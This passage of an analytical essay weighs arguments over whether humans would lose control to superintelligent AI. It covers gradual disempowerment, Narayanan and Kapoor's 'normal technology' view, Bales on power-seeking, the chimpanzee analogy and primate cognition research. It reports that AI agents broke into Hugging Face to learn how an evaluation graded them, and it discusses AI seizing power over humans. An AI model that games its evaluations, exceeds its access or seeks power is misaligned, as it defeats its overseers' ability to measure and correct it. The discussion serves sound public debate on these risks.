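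Early data from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, show that potentially disempowering conversations with AI became more common over time. Users tended to like these conversations at the time but to rate them poorly once they seemed to have acted on the results. This fits Boudreaux's suggestion that losing agency may feel like a convenience. But the study concerns individuals, and someone who lets a chatbot write a personal message still has as much say as before over how their country is governed.

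### Whether people would push back

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment leave out people's resistance. The accounts by Kulveit and colleagues and by Kasirzadeh include feedback that makes each problem worse but none that counteracts it. People in these scenarios drift towards disaster without organising, protesting or changing their minds, which Jedlička finds implausible given the history of earlier technologies.

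He adds that people respond to what they expect as well as to what has happened. A healthy bank can fail because its customers believe it will. Similarly, the expectation of very powerful AI could cause a sudden break in society before any such AI exists. Jedlička calls this break a "social singularity".

The rise in Americans' opposition to local data centres during 2026 is some evidence for this view. But Kulveit and colleagues do discuss resistance. They think AI could help governments predict and suppress unrest, and that a country that limited its use of AI would fall behind its rivals. Jedlička's objection is therefore most convincing for the early years, when governments still need human workers and soldiers. Jedlička expects conflict to make the future branch, reverse or change abruptly, which could hurt people as well as protect them.

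*How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal proposal for companies that AI systems would run and humans would own, argues that humans can deal with disempowerment through politics because they will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. This holds as long as votes determine what officials do, which Kulveit and colleagues doubt. The disagreement is over whether the right to vote would still matter if AI wrote the laws, advised the ministers and ran the police.

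### Why people and institutions might keep control

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect control to stay with people and organisations. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, they compare AI to electricity and the internet. They think it may transform society but reject treating it as a separate species. In a later essay, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they stress that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable.

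Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish capability, which is what a system can do, from power, which is its ability to change the world. Power also depends on tools, money, access and authority. For example, a brilliant legal program has no power over a court that refuses to admit it. They call superintelligence, as people usually imagine it, an incoherent idea, partly because it conflates capability with power.

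They also expect AI to change society slowly, because inventing a method, turning it into a useful product and persuading organisations to adopt it each take time. Meanwhile, people can develop many forms of control, including audits, monitoring, fail-safes and rules that give each system only the permissions it needs. Some of these work even if the overseer is less intelligent than the system. For example, requiring two signatures for large payments protects a bank even if a clerk is cleverer than the manager.

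*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical essay, summarises another part of their view, that controlling AI will make up a growing share of people's work. If so, automation would give people a new role in decisions instead of removing them.

The distinction between capability and power is sound, but it may not be enough to keep humans in control. Persuasion, strategy and earning money are capabilities, and people have always used them to gain power. A system far better at all of them might gain power without anyone deliberately granting it authority in a single step. Restrictions on an AI also work only while people maintain them. A firm that limits its AI to a few permissions may relax the limits when a competitor does, particularly if nothing has gone wrong for several years.

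Kulveit and colleagues also expect the loss of control to be gradual, so slow adoption doesn't settle their disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor either. Narayanan and Kapoor expect institutions to use the time to adapt and keep humans in charge, while Kulveit and colleagues expect the same institutions to find more and more reasons to manage without people.

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, called the idea of an existential threat from AI "preposterously ridiculous" in 2023, as Bales notes. He has long argued that engineers can build AI systems that pursue only the objectives people give them, within guardrails built into their design. He doesn't think today's language models work this way, and he expects better systems to replace them.

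So misbehaviour by current models does not refute LeCun. But his argument depends on an engineering achievement that nobody has yet demonstrated in a superintelligence, and MIRI, in predicting wrong goals, predicts that developers will not manage it in time. Even a successful design would protect people only if companies chose it over cheaper or more capable ones. LeCun's two fellow prizewinners take the threat seriously, so eminence in the field does not settle who is right.

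The computer scientist Cal Newport is sceptical for another reason. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (2026), he says that nobody knows how to build a superintelligence, or even whether one is possible, and that enlarging language models won't be nearly enough. He dismisses the hope that AI will work out the remaining steps by improving itself. If he is right, humans are unlikely to lose control soon. But his argument gives no reason to think that humans would keep the final say if superintelligence did arrive. His confidence about the pace of progress also deserves some caution, since the forecasters in the 2022 tournament underestimated that pace.

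Both sides now cite the events of 2026. In July, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face to find out how an evaluation was grading them. Later that month, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support international work on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) reports that AI safety researchers have largely treated such incidents as an alignment crisis that will get harder to solve, and seeks a middle ground between their view and that of cybersecurity experts. *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* (Sinha, 2026) attributes the panic about rogue minds to misleading metaphors. Worried experts can take the letter as testimony from people who know the technology well, but it supports slowing down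 more clearly than it supports any estimate of the danger. The break-in shows that AI agents can act against their developers' wishes, but it doesn't show that people would be unable to regain control.

### Whether power for AI means less power for humans

Humans could lose the final say over decisions and still live well. Few experts predict exactly this, but the sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 study came close, and *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* does too. Hinton hopes that AI might care for people as a mother cares for her baby.

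Writers on AI takeover often try to show that AI will gain great power, and then assume that humans will lose theirs. Bales tests this assumption, starting with a simple argument for it. The argument is that AI systems will gain power, and that whenever one party gains power, another loses it, so AI will disempower someone, probably humans.

The argument that power-seeking AI systems would necessarily disempower humans fails because it uses "power" in two senses. The reason to expect AI systems to seek power is that money, technology and resources help with almost any goal. These provide power to do things, which one party can gain without anyone else losing it. For example, a researcher who finds a cure for cancer may become rich, while her patients also become able to do more. The other sense is illegitimate power over others, which is the only kind that necessarily disempowers someone.

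Bales then looks for better arguments and suggests that AI systems might seek power over humans to use their labour or to stop them from interfering. The systems would have to be strong enough to overpower humans but not so strong that human labour and resistance no longer mattered to them, a range Bales calls the "Goldilocks zone". AI might pass through this zone if progress is fairly continuous. But any system able to dominate humans might already have too little to gain from doing so, or it might dominate them for a while and then leave them alone.

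Even within this range, force might not be an AI system's best option. Countries often get what they want from each other through trade, because war is destructive and its outcome uncertain. An AI system that attacked humans would risk retaliation, and humans could use AI systems they still controlled or form alliances with other AI systems. This is also a reply to Aguirre's argument from conflict, which is most convincing if humans face a single superintelligence without help. But trade would not necessarily leave humans with the final say, just as a country that depends on one buyer for its exports may have to do much of what that buyer wants.

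Humans could also lose power as a side effect of AI using land, energy and other resources, regardless of whether humans are useful or threatening to it. This risk depends largely on how broad the system's goals are. A program that must advise on one share purchase within the next minute needs few resources, whereas one that must make as much money as possible, with no time limit, could always use more. Bales considers it an open question whether AI systems will develop such broad goals. He adds that modest goals still carry some risk if enough systems have them, because many small demands can together exhaust an area's resources.

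He also describes how humans could do well without deciding much. AI systems that controlled the rest of the galaxy might leave humans the Earth because they cared a little about human flourishing and autonomy. They might also do so for purely selfish reasons, if humans had weapons that could survive a first attack and the Earth's resources were not worth the risk of retaliation.

Bales concludes that the case for disempowerment is relatively strong if AI systems are far more capable than humans, have very broad goals and seek power without limit. He thinks the arguments for these assumptions are speculative, and he guesses that AI will not seek power insatiably, partly because people will act to reduce the risk. His test covers only cases in which AI systems actively take power, but the losses that Kulveit and colleagues describe could happen without any AI system seeking anything for itself.

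### Whether humans could live well without leverage

*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) challenges the hope that humans would continue to do well after losing influence. Its main result is that an AI system's gains from trading with humans fall to zero as it stops depending on them, so trade can protect humans only temporarily.

According to the paper, human leverage is sufficient only as long as the following condition holds:

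AI's dependence on humans + AI's cost of conflict > the share that humans need

Suppose, with invented numbers, that humans need 2% of all resources. If an AI system took that share, it would lose 1% without human cooperation and another 3% in the conflict, so it does better by leaving humans their share. Later, the system no longer needs humans and would lose only 0.5% in a conflict, so it has a selfish reason to take the 2%.

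An optimist could reply that economic growth will make humans cheap to support. If AI makes the economy a hundred times larger, the people who needed 2% of it may need only 0.02%, which is again less than the cost of a conflict. The paper answers that humans need land, food and energy, which an AI system may also want. Economic growth does not make land a hundred times more plentiful, and a system that can outbid humans for it leaves them with less even if it never attacks them.

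The same answer applies to the hope that AI will leave humans alone, which is reasonable only if AI can achieve its goals without the resources humans use. A system with narrow goals might be able to, but one with the unlimited goals that worry Bales probably could not.

The paper allows for two kinds of protection. Humans would keep some leverage over AI if they controlled computing resources such as chips and data centres. Laws could also protect humans, if those laws remained binding after that leverage was gone. Courts, for instance, make companies pay the pensions they promised to people whose work they no longer need. Humans without leverage would need either an enforcer that AI could not overrule or AI systems that obeyed the law without being forced to.

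## The chimpanzee analogy and the argument inside it

The fear of losing control to cleverer machines is older than the comparison with apes. Alan Turing and I. J. Good gave the best-known early warnings without relying on that comparison. Nick Bostrom and Stuart Russell later wrote about gorillas and Eliezer Yudkowsky about chimpanzees, and Elon Musk has since brought the chimpanzee version to a much wider audience. They don't all use the comparison to make the same argument.

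### From Turing's rats to Russell's gorillas

Turing raised the danger in two radio talks in about 1951. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), written for the BBC discussion programme *The '51 Society*, he said people should expect machines to take control at some stage. In *Can Digital Computers Think?*, broadcast on BBC Radio on 15 May 1951, he compared the danger to the possibility that "the pig or the rat" might supersede humans.

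The pig and the rat stand for the machines here, whereas chimpanzees in the later analogy stand for humans. Turing thought people had stopped worrying about pigs and rats because they had lived with these animals for so long without seeing them become much more intelligent. He thought machines would almost certainly overtake humans within a thousand years, if they did so at all. He expected people to feel greatly humbled as a species even if they kept the machines subservient, for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments.

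Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defines such a machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better one, which could design one better still. Good called the machine the last invention humans need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He therefore left open who would be in charge, but he gave a reason to expect the gap in intelligence between machines and humans to become very large. The passage doesn't compare humans with animals.

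In the preface to *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom observes that the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas, and suggests that humanity's fate would depend in the same way on what a superintelligence did. The comparison leaves open whether the result would be good or bad.

Russell named it the gorilla problem in *Human Compatible* (2019). About ten million years ago, he writes, the ancestors of modern gorillas accidentally gave rise to the genetic lineage that led to humans. Gorillas now have only as much of a future as humans allow them. The problem is whether humans can keep their supremacy and autonomy once machines are substantially more intelligent than they are. Russell treats this as an open question, and the last part of his book proposes a way to design AI that stays beneficial to people.

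Others have retold the gorilla problem with slightly different emphases. Shah, in *Can We Really Control AI?*, stresses that gorillas' existence depends on human will. Campanella (2024), in *Which AI Risks Matter?*, notes that humans and gorillas still share almost 98% of their genes, and considers an intelligence that could marginalise humanity as plausible as human evolution.

### Chimpanzees as a test for other arguments

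Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, used chimpanzees for a different purpose in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). Chollet, who created the deep learning software Keras, had argued that AI could not rapidly improve itself far beyond human intelligence. Yudkowsky tested several of Chollet's arguments by asking whether they would also imply that humans could not be much smarter than chimpanzees, since any argument that implied this had to be wrong.

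| Chollet's argument | Yudkowsky's reply |
|---|---|
| People with exceptional intelligence do not take over the world, so a superhuman AI would not either | The smartest chimpanzees do not build rockets, but humans have walked on the Moon |
| A mind is only one part of a system that includes its body, its environment and its culture | This is true of chimpanzees too, and humans are still much smarter |
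| A brain with smarter parts would have more trouble coordinating them | This would prove that humans cannot be much smarter than chimpanzees |

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whom Chollet's essay "profoundly annoyed", also disputed the claim that exceptional people achieve nothing exceptional. In a reply that Yudkowsky quotes, he simply named von Neumann, Newton and Einstein.

Yudkowsky's test is good because a single counterexample refutes a claim that something is impossible. The test does not show that a superintelligence would take control, and Yudkowsky says explicitly that he is only judging Chollet's arguments. Using the case of humans and chimpanzees to predict what AI will do is much harder, because the case has to be typical of what happens when one kind of mind greatly surpasses another.

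Yudkowsky does, however, make one claim about power. Chollet had mocked the idea of intelligence as a superpower that lets its holders reshape their environment, and Yudkowsky replied that this was a good description of a human from a chimpanzee's perspective. He compared it to showing someone in 1517 the design for an air conditioner. They could not recognise it as a way to cool a house, because they would not know how a gas's temperature depends on its pressure.

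If people were in the same position with a superintelligence's plans, they would not know which ones to overrule. But the person from 1517 would notice that the house had cooled, and people might likewise judge some of the plans by their results, as a board of directors does.

### Musk's chimpanzees and Tegmark's new species

Musk has used the comparison for years, and his conclusion has become more optimistic. In an earlier interview, reported in Axios' *Elon Musk*, he said that when humans became much smarter than other primates, they pushed those primates "into a very small habitat". He warned that the same could happen to humans and complained that people were not paying attention.

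In July 2026, Zanny Minton Beddoes, the editor-in-chief of *The Economist*, asked Musk whether humans would still be in control in ten years. He thought it unlikely, according to the transcript, *Elon Musk on AI* (2026). He argued that the gap between AI and humans would be vastly greater than the one between humans and chimpanzees, and "it's hard to imagine that the chimpanzees would be in charge". But he also thought the most likely outcome was an age of abundance, in which people could have anything they could think of. The News International's *Musk says 'enjoy the ride' on AI, hours before control crisis* (2026) reports that he recorded the interview the day before OpenAI revealed the break-in at Hugging Face, so he was not reacting to it.

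Musk used the chimpanzee comparison again in a conversation with his biographer Walter Isaacson, recorded on 6 August and released on 20 October. Isaacson told Allen (2026), in *Musk tells Isaacson "AI and robots" will need to fix deficit*, that he started his podcast, *The Builders*, to press the people building AI on its dangers. According to iFeng's *马斯克发出惊人预言* (2026), a Chinese news report, Musk said that chimpanzees cannot direct humans and that humans would find it just as hard to make a far more intelligent AI obey them. But he added that such an AI might have little interest in ruling people, just as humans usually leave chimpanzees in the forest alone.

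In the edited Chinese translation in Huxiu's *马斯克谈超级智能与具身智能* (2026), the chimpanzees live in a nature reserve, where humans set the boundary and otherwise leave them alone. Chimpanzees in a forest may live there only because nobody has wanted the land yet, whereas a reserve exists because humans decided to protect it, a decision they can reverse.

The physicist Max Tegmark, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, drew a darker conclusion the same month. InternetUA's *Надрозумний ШІ може стати новим видом* (2026), a Ukrainian report of his interview with Brian Keating, says that Tegmark regards superintelligent AI as a new species. He defines a species as something that can preserve its own complexity and copy itself. Software can already be copied, and he expects robots to be able to clear land, build factories and manufacture more robots.

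Tegmark sees a real risk that humans would begin to annoy superintelligent robots if the robots ran the Earth and humans had no influence over their decisions. This could lead to conflict even if no robot wanted humans dead. He imagines robots deciding to cover California with data centres. When people try to stop the robots from demolishing their homes, the robots treat them as an obstacle and justify their response as self-defence.

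In this passage, Tegmark assumes that humans lose influence and describes what might follow. He expects this loss because people who say humans will always be in charge do not explain how they would control billions of faster, more intelligent machines that share what they learn almost instantly. This is more a challenge to his opponents than a proof, but it is fair and doesn't depend on a comparison with animals.

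### The argument in five steps

People who use the analogy usually leave most of the reasoning unstated. Written out in full, it goes roughly like this:

1. Humans control the fate of chimpanzees.
2. They do so because humans are more intelligent.
3. Superintelligence would exceed humans in intelligence by at least as much as humans exceed chimpanzees.
4. No other difference between the two cases matters.
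5. So superintelligence would control the fate of humans.

Humans can control the fate of wild chimpanzees without telling them where to sleep or whom to groom. For example, a government might have to choose between allowing a logging road through their forest and making the forest a national park. The chimpanzees would do far better with the park, but they have no part in the decision and cannot appeal against it, which in Bales's terms is disenfranchisement.

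The loggers, ministers and conservationists in this example want different things, and the chimpanzees still have no say. The conclusion therefore doesn't require a single superintelligence with one plan. Many AI systems that disagreed with each other could leave humans in the same position, unless humans could form alliances with some of them, which chimpanzees cannot do with people.

**The claim about intelligence** is that humans are in charge because they are smarter. Showing that humans are both smarter and in charge doesn't prove this, since something else might explain why they are in charge. *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, a forum post responding to Yudkowsky's use of the analogy, points out that chimpanzees do not dominate leopards.

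The argument also depends on what "intelligence" means. Chollet had denied that intelligence is general, and argued that an octopus is specialised in being an octopus just as a human is specialised in being human. Yudkowsky replied that humans have nuclear weapons and octopuses don't, and that Chollet could call this gap whatever he liked. This avoids a dispute over words, but makes the argument less informative. If "more intelligent" just means "better at getting things done in the world", it is almost true by definition that the more intelligent species has more power. The argument then rests on the third premise, which becomes the claim that AI will be far better than humans at getting things done in the world. Narayanan and Kapoor, who distinguish capability from power, would dispute that claim.

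If "intelligence" has a narrower meaning, such as skill at reasoning and planning, it is easier to believe that AI will far exceed humans, but less obvious that intelligence alone put humans in charge of chimpanzees. The argument works only if the word has the same meaning in both premises.

**The size of the gap** is hard to measure, because no agreed scale includes chimpanzees, humans and AI. Musk told Isaacson that it is hard to imagine humans controlling digital intelligence once its total is a million times that of biological intelligence. But a total can grow just by adding more systems. A million copies of a skilled accountant would have a lot of intelligence in total, but no single copy would surpass an ordinary accountant by as much as a human surpasses a chimpanzee. Good's argument is more relevant, because it gives a reason to expect each machine to be better than the last.

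**The claim that nothing else matters** is the most ambitious and the one people mention least. One difference that would let humans keep the final say is enough to reject the argument here. The obvious one is that people design AI, whereas chimpanzees did not design humans. Russell warns about gorillas but still hopes for a good outcome, because he thinks the right design could make humanity's position different from theirs. LeCun relies on a similar difference when he expects engineers to build guardrails into AI. Both can still accept that humans control the fate of chimpanzees because humans are smarter.

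The conclusion could mean that superintelligence would be *able* to decide what happens to humans, or that it would do so. Musk's remarks to Isaacson support only the first, weaker reading, since he suggests that AI might not bother to rule. An AI with this ability might leave nearly every decision to people, but they would not have the final say on any matter it cared about.

### Extinction, neglect or protection

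The same analogy has led people to three very different predictions about what would happen to humans.

One possible outcome is extinction. *On the Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion*, a 2017 post on the computer science blog Windows on Theory, describes the basic fear as AI that treats humans about as kindly as humans treated the Neanderthals, who are extinct. Tegmark's story about California could also end in extinction.

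Another is neglect, as in Musk's forest, where AI has better things to do than interfere with people. The remaining prediction is that AI would deliberately keep humans safe, as in the nature reserve. Musk's reason is his hope that a truthful and curious AI would find a thriving humanity more interesting than an empty universe, and would therefore want humanity to continue. But curiosity has led humans to experiment on chimpanzees in laboratories as well as to watch them patiently in the wild.

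Humans have treated chimpanzees in all three ways. They have killed them and cleared their forests, ignored them in places nobody wanted, and protected them in reserves. The gap in intelligence was the same each time, but the humans involved wanted different things. The neuroscientist Christof Koch makes a similar point about AI in *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?*, his Scientific American review of Bostrom's book. He writes that the danger from a superintelligent machine depends on its ultimate goals, not on how smart it is.

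So the analogy can't show whether AI would kill people, ignore them or look after them. Each prediction needs another premise about AI's goals. The prediction of extinction, for example, might rest on the premise that AI would have the broad goals Bales discusses.

The only outcome common to extinction, the reserve and neglect is that humans lose their say. This is least obvious with neglect, because chimpanzees in a forest that nobody wants can do as they please. But their freedom lasts only until a mining company finds something valuable under the trees, and they can do nothing to extend it. People whom AI ignored would be in the same position. They might run their own towns, courts and parliaments for centuries, but only because AI had no use for what they had.

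Musk can therefore expect both a loss of control and an age of abundance without contradicting himself. But his optimism depends on hopes about what AI will want, and the chimpanzee analogy doesn't support those hopes.

### Ants, horses, pets and babies

When speakers replace the chimpanzees with another animal, they usually want to make one of these outcomes easier to imagine, but the change can also weaken a premise.

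**Ants** illustrate indifference well. As Tegmark says, people destroy ants that get in their way, and a builder who paves over a nest bears the ants no ill will. The gap in intelligence is also much larger than between humans and chimpanzees, which fits the view that AI will be millions of times more capable than humans. But humans have much less control over the fate of ants than over that of chimpanzees. People can destroy any nest they find, but they have never come close to eradicating ants, which are too small, numerous and widespread. Humans, unlike ants, can also protest, bargain and understand a threat, which could help them or, as in Tegmark's story about California, bring them into conflict with the machines.

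**Horses** illustrate the argument that humans would be safe only as long as AI depended on them. Tegmark notes that people keep horses because they are useful or because people like them. Cars and tractors replaced most working horses during the twentieth century, and the number of horses fell sharply in many countries, although nobody had anything against them. The comparison is less suited to showing what happens when one species outthinks another, because humans control horses largely through taming and selective breeding. It better illustrates what happens to workers whom nobody needs.

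**Pets** show most clearly that a life can be comfortable without any say in how it is lived. A dog may be safer, healthier and better fed than a wolf, but its owner decides where it lives and whether it has puppies. The comparison helps show what people would lose even if AI treated them well. However, it assumes that AI would be fond of humans, which worried experts doubt. People also bred dogs over thousands of years to be good company.

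Researchers still disagree about why Neanderthals died out, and Neanderthals interbred with modern humans, so their extinction is uncertain evidence that a small advantage for one group can be fatal to another. Neanderthals were also much closer to modern humans than chimpanzees are, and we can infer little about a very large gap from a small one.

Hinton's comparison of AI to a mother with her baby is a similar analogy, but it shows that the weaker side can have influence despite a large gap in ability. A baby is far less capable than its mother and could not overrule her on anything, but its crying can get her out of bed several times a night. The baby has this influence because evolution gave mothers a strong urge to respond, and developers would have to give a superintelligence something similar on purpose.

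## Whether intelligence explains human power over chimpanzees

Humans control the fate of chimpanzees. *Concerted conservation actions to support chimpanzee cultures* (Wessling, Whiten and colleagues, 2025) reports that Africa once had between one and two million chimpanzees and now has fewer than 460,000. It cites a prediction that the number will fall by more than half over the next 75 years. *Illegal Hunting and Chimpanzee Distribution in the Seringbara Region* (2026) reports that the western subspecies declined by 80% between 1990 and 2014, to about 52,800 animals. The main causes are disease, poaching, the pet trade, and the loss of forest to farms, mines and roads.

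In the chimpanzee analogy, humans have power over chimpanzees because they are more intelligent, and the obvious evidence for this is brain size. An adult human's brain is about 1,350 cubic centimetres and an adult chimpanzee's about 385, according to *Evolution, development, and plasticity of the human brain*. But if human power comes mainly from something else, a machine could surpass humans in intelligence without gaining the same power over them.

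### Toddlers and apes on the same tests

If humans were better than other apes at thinking in general, their advantage should be about as large at finding hidden food as at working out what someone else is trying to do. Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, tested this prediction on 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans from sanctuaries, and on 105 German children aged two and a half, who had been talking for about a year but were years away from school. Each participant spent three to five hours on 16 tasks, some about objects and others about people.

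| Correct responses | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Using a stick to reach a reward | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| Using a noise to locate a hidden reward | 85% | 61% | 56% |
| All social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Solving a problem after watching someone else solve it | 86% | 10% | 7% |

The children and chimpanzees did equally well on the physical tasks, but the children scored twice as high on the social ones. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that humans have evolved special skills for learning from and communicating with other people, and that children use these skills to acquire most of their other abilities.

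The children had much bigger brains than the chimpanzees but were no better at reasoning about objects. A human's brain is about 400 cubic centimetres at birth, already slightly larger than an adult chimpanzee's, and it grows rapidly for the next two years.

However, the chimpanzees were ten years old on average, and a ten-year-old human would presumably have beaten them easily at nearly everything. Herrmann and colleagues would attribute much of the older child's advantage to learning from others, but children's brains also mature. Testing children at a single age cannot separate the two explanations.

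The children also did better on some physical tasks, such as using a noise to work out where a reward was. So Herrmann and colleagues acknowledge that the distinctive human ability may be to understand hidden causes in general, including other people's thoughts. That would be closer to what people usually mean by intelligence.

The tests may also be poor at detecting differences in general intelligence. *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery* (Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer, 2012) reports that 18 macaques and baboons did about as well on them as the apes. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports a similar result for birds. If a test can't distinguish a chimpanzee from a macaque, a tie between chimpanzees and toddlers is weak evidence that they reason equally well. The large gap in learning from a demonstration is harder to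 attribute to poor tests.

### A box with three prizes

Knowledge accumulates only if people learn what others have discovered and then go further. Dean, Kendal and colleagues (2012), in *Identification of the Social and Cognitive Processes Underlying Human Cumulative Culture*, built a puzzle box to see whether groups of children, chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys would do this. Sliding a door released carrot. Pressing a button let the door slide further and released apple, and turning a dial let it slide further still and released grapes. The children got stickers instead, with more attractive ones at each stage.

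Four groups of chimpanzees had 30 hours each with the box. Of their 33 members, one reached the grapes and four more reached the apple. In four other groups, the team first trained one female to complete all three stages, but her example helped the others very little. The capuchins had 53 hours, and none reached the final stage. The 35 children, aged three and four, had only two and a half hours, but 15 reached the final stage.

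The children worked on the box together. They gave each other instructions such as "push that button there", copied what others did, and gave away 215 of the stickers they had won. Dean and colleagues saw no chimpanzee or capuchin teach another or voluntarily give another food. Every child who reached the final stage had copied others, received instruction or received a gift, while seven of the eight who failed the first stage had done none of these.

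The team also found no evidence that the apes failed because dominant animals monopolised the box, because others stole their food, or because nobody watched low-ranking inventors.

In Scientific American's *Sharing the Wealth (of Knowledge)*, the psychologist Robert Kurzban praised the experiment but cautioned that its findings were mainly correlations. Dean and colleagues reply that teaching and gifts came from other children, so a child's own ability can't easily explain why the child received them. But a child who stayed near the box longer would have had more chances both to receive help and to solve it.

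The primatologist Victoria Horner raised another problem in National Geographic's *Why humans stand on giant shoulders, but chimps and monkeys don't*. The chimpanzees were working for food and the children for stickers, and the children might have been less generous with sweets. Horner thought the data showed that cumulative culture is extremely rare in chimpanzees, if it exists, but didn't prove that it is totally absent.

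### Whether chimpanzees can learn what they fail to invent

Some researchers think chimpanzees never copy know-how from each other. On this view, apparent traditions such as cracking nuts with stones arise because each chimpanzee works out the technique for itself, perhaps after seeing others show an interest in the nuts. Chimpanzee culture would then contain only what a single chimpanzee could invent.

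van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues (2024), in *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate*, tested this with 66 chimpanzees in two groups at a sanctuary in Zambia. They installed a kind of vending machine in each enclosure. To get peanuts, a chimpanzee had to fetch a wooden ball, pull out a drawer, hold it open against a spring, put the ball in and let the drawer close. In three months, with about 75 balls lying around each machine, no chimpanzee managed it.

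The researchers then trained one female from each group and let the others watch. Over the next two months, 14 of them learned the skill, each after being near a successful chimpanzee at least nine times. Those who had seen more successes tended to learn sooner. One chimpanzee, Rachel, learned after nine observations and went on to operate the machine 926 times, while another, Renate, was nearby for 406 successes and never learned.

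So chimpanzees can apparently learn a skill from others that they don't invent themselves, at least within a few months. But van Leeuwen and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the learners copied the technique itself or mainly learned which objects mattered. Results also differ between tasks. In *Naïve, adult, captive chimpanzees do not socially learn how to make and use sharp stone tools*, four chimpanzees at the same sanctuary failed to learn toolmaking from human demonstrations, though four is a very small sample.

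Wild chimpanzees seem to help each other learn to some extent. *Savanna chimpanzee tool and fruit transfers facilitate the transmission of technological behaviours* (2026) describes mothers who give their infants tools and encourage them to try, but adds that nobody knows how widespread such teaching is. Cumulative culture also requires later learners to improve a skill, and they had no reason to do that with the Zambian machine. According to *The evolution of the concepts of 'primate culture' in Western science* (2026), researchers still disagree about whether any nonhuman primate has cumulative culture.

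### Modern brains without modern power

Individual intelligence alone can't explain when humans became so powerful. *The evolution of modern human brain shape*, a study of the braincases of 20 fossil humans, found that brain size was already within today's range 300,000 years ago. Farming began only about 12,000 years ago and writing about 5,000 years ago. For most of their existence, humans with brains as large as ours had no cities, metal tools or engines.

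Brain shape may matter as well as size. *The evolution of modern human brain organization*, an account of the same research, reports that only fossils younger than 35,000 years have the rounded brain shape of people today. The change probably happened between about 100,000 and 35,000 years ago, roughly when people spread from Africa across Asia to Australia. It might therefore have contributed to that expansion, but it came far too early to explain farming or the Industrial Revolution.

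In *The cultural niche*, Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011) think humans succeed mainly because they learn from each other. They accept that the average human is probably smarter than the average chimpanzee in areas such as planning and causal reasoning. But they argue that nobody is smart enough to work out alone how to survive in even one of the many environments where people live. Their opponents, who include the psychologist Steven Pinker, think people succeed mainly by reasoning about cause and effect and inventing solutions as they need them. In Pinker's view, culture helps by letting people share those solutions easily.

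Boyd and colleagues test the two views against the fate of stranded explorers. In 1845, Sir John Franklin set out to find the Northwest Passage with two ships, a large library and food for three years. Ice trapped the ships near King William Island in the Canadian Arctic, and all 129 men died, mostly of starvation and scurvy. Yet Boyd notes in *Culture* that Inuit had been raising children in the region for at least 700 years. The Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the same island from 1903. He learned from the local people how to make skin clothing and hunt seals, and he and his crew survived.

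Franklin's men were as intelligent as the Inuit, so intelligence can't explain why they starved where the Inuit survived. The comparison is imperfect, because 129 men in one place needed far more food than a small Inuit camp, and lead from their tins may have poisoned them. But losing knowledge can also harm people in their own homeland. In the 1820s, an epidemic apparently killed the older, more knowledgeable members of the Polar Inuit in Greenland. The survivors remembered kayaks and bows but could not make them, and their numbers fell. They regained these tools only when other Inuit arrived in about 1862.

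Knowledge can also build up without anyone fully understanding it. In 1824, a Greenland hunter called Jens Reimer tried to steady his kayak for firing a gun by attaching a rudder like those on European ships, but it worked badly. Younger hunters copied him, made even cruder ones, and hid them under the water out of embarrassment. The hidden rudders turned out to hold the kayak steady, and hunters improved the design over the next fifty years.

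*Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study of cultural evolution* describes laboratory studies with similar results, including some in which people passed designs for objects such as paper aeroplanes from one person to the next. Designs can improve even if nobody correctly understands why, as long as people copy the successful ones. Improvements are more likely to accumulate when people can teach or talk to each other, and when groups are larger or partly connected.

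The writer David Chapman argues against the chimpanzee analogy in a passage from his book *Better without AI*, quoted in the comments on *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*. He says that humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees for hundreds of thousands of years, and he attributes their later rise mainly to culture. He also thinks nobody really knows how much intelligence contributes to science and technology.

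Chapman's claim about early humans is somewhat exaggerated. People were living beside the Arctic Ocean 30,000 years ago, while chimpanzees have never left tropical Africa. But even Boyd, Richerson and Henrich, in *The cultural evolution of technology*, say that until recently human artefacts were not obviously more complex than those of animals with little intelligence and no cultural learning. Humans might not have ranked far above other species in power 200,000 years ago.

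### A step that can happen only once

Magnus Vinding's *Chimps, Humans, and AI* uses the same history to argue that AI could not repeat the human advance. Vinding argues that humans differ from chimpanzees in two "zero-to-one" ways, meaning that humans do two things chimpanzees don't do at all. Humans use symbolic language, which can describe things as remote as the future of the universe, and they improve on the tools of earlier generations. Even an AI that did both better than humans would not be the first to do them.

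Going from no biology to the theory of evolution, for instance, was a bigger step than any refinement of the theory is likely to be. Vinding also quotes the economist Robin Hanson, who argues that future machines won't be as incomprehensible to humans as humans are to goldfish. He says goldfish don't understand humans because they don't seem to understand anything abstract, whereas humans have whole sciences of how minds work.

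Vinding's argument is persuasive about whether people could understand a superintelligence, but much less so about whether they could control it. Geologists understand earthquakes but can't stop them. Similarly, people might understand in general terms what a superintelligence was doing, including how it was gaining power, and still be unable to overrule it.

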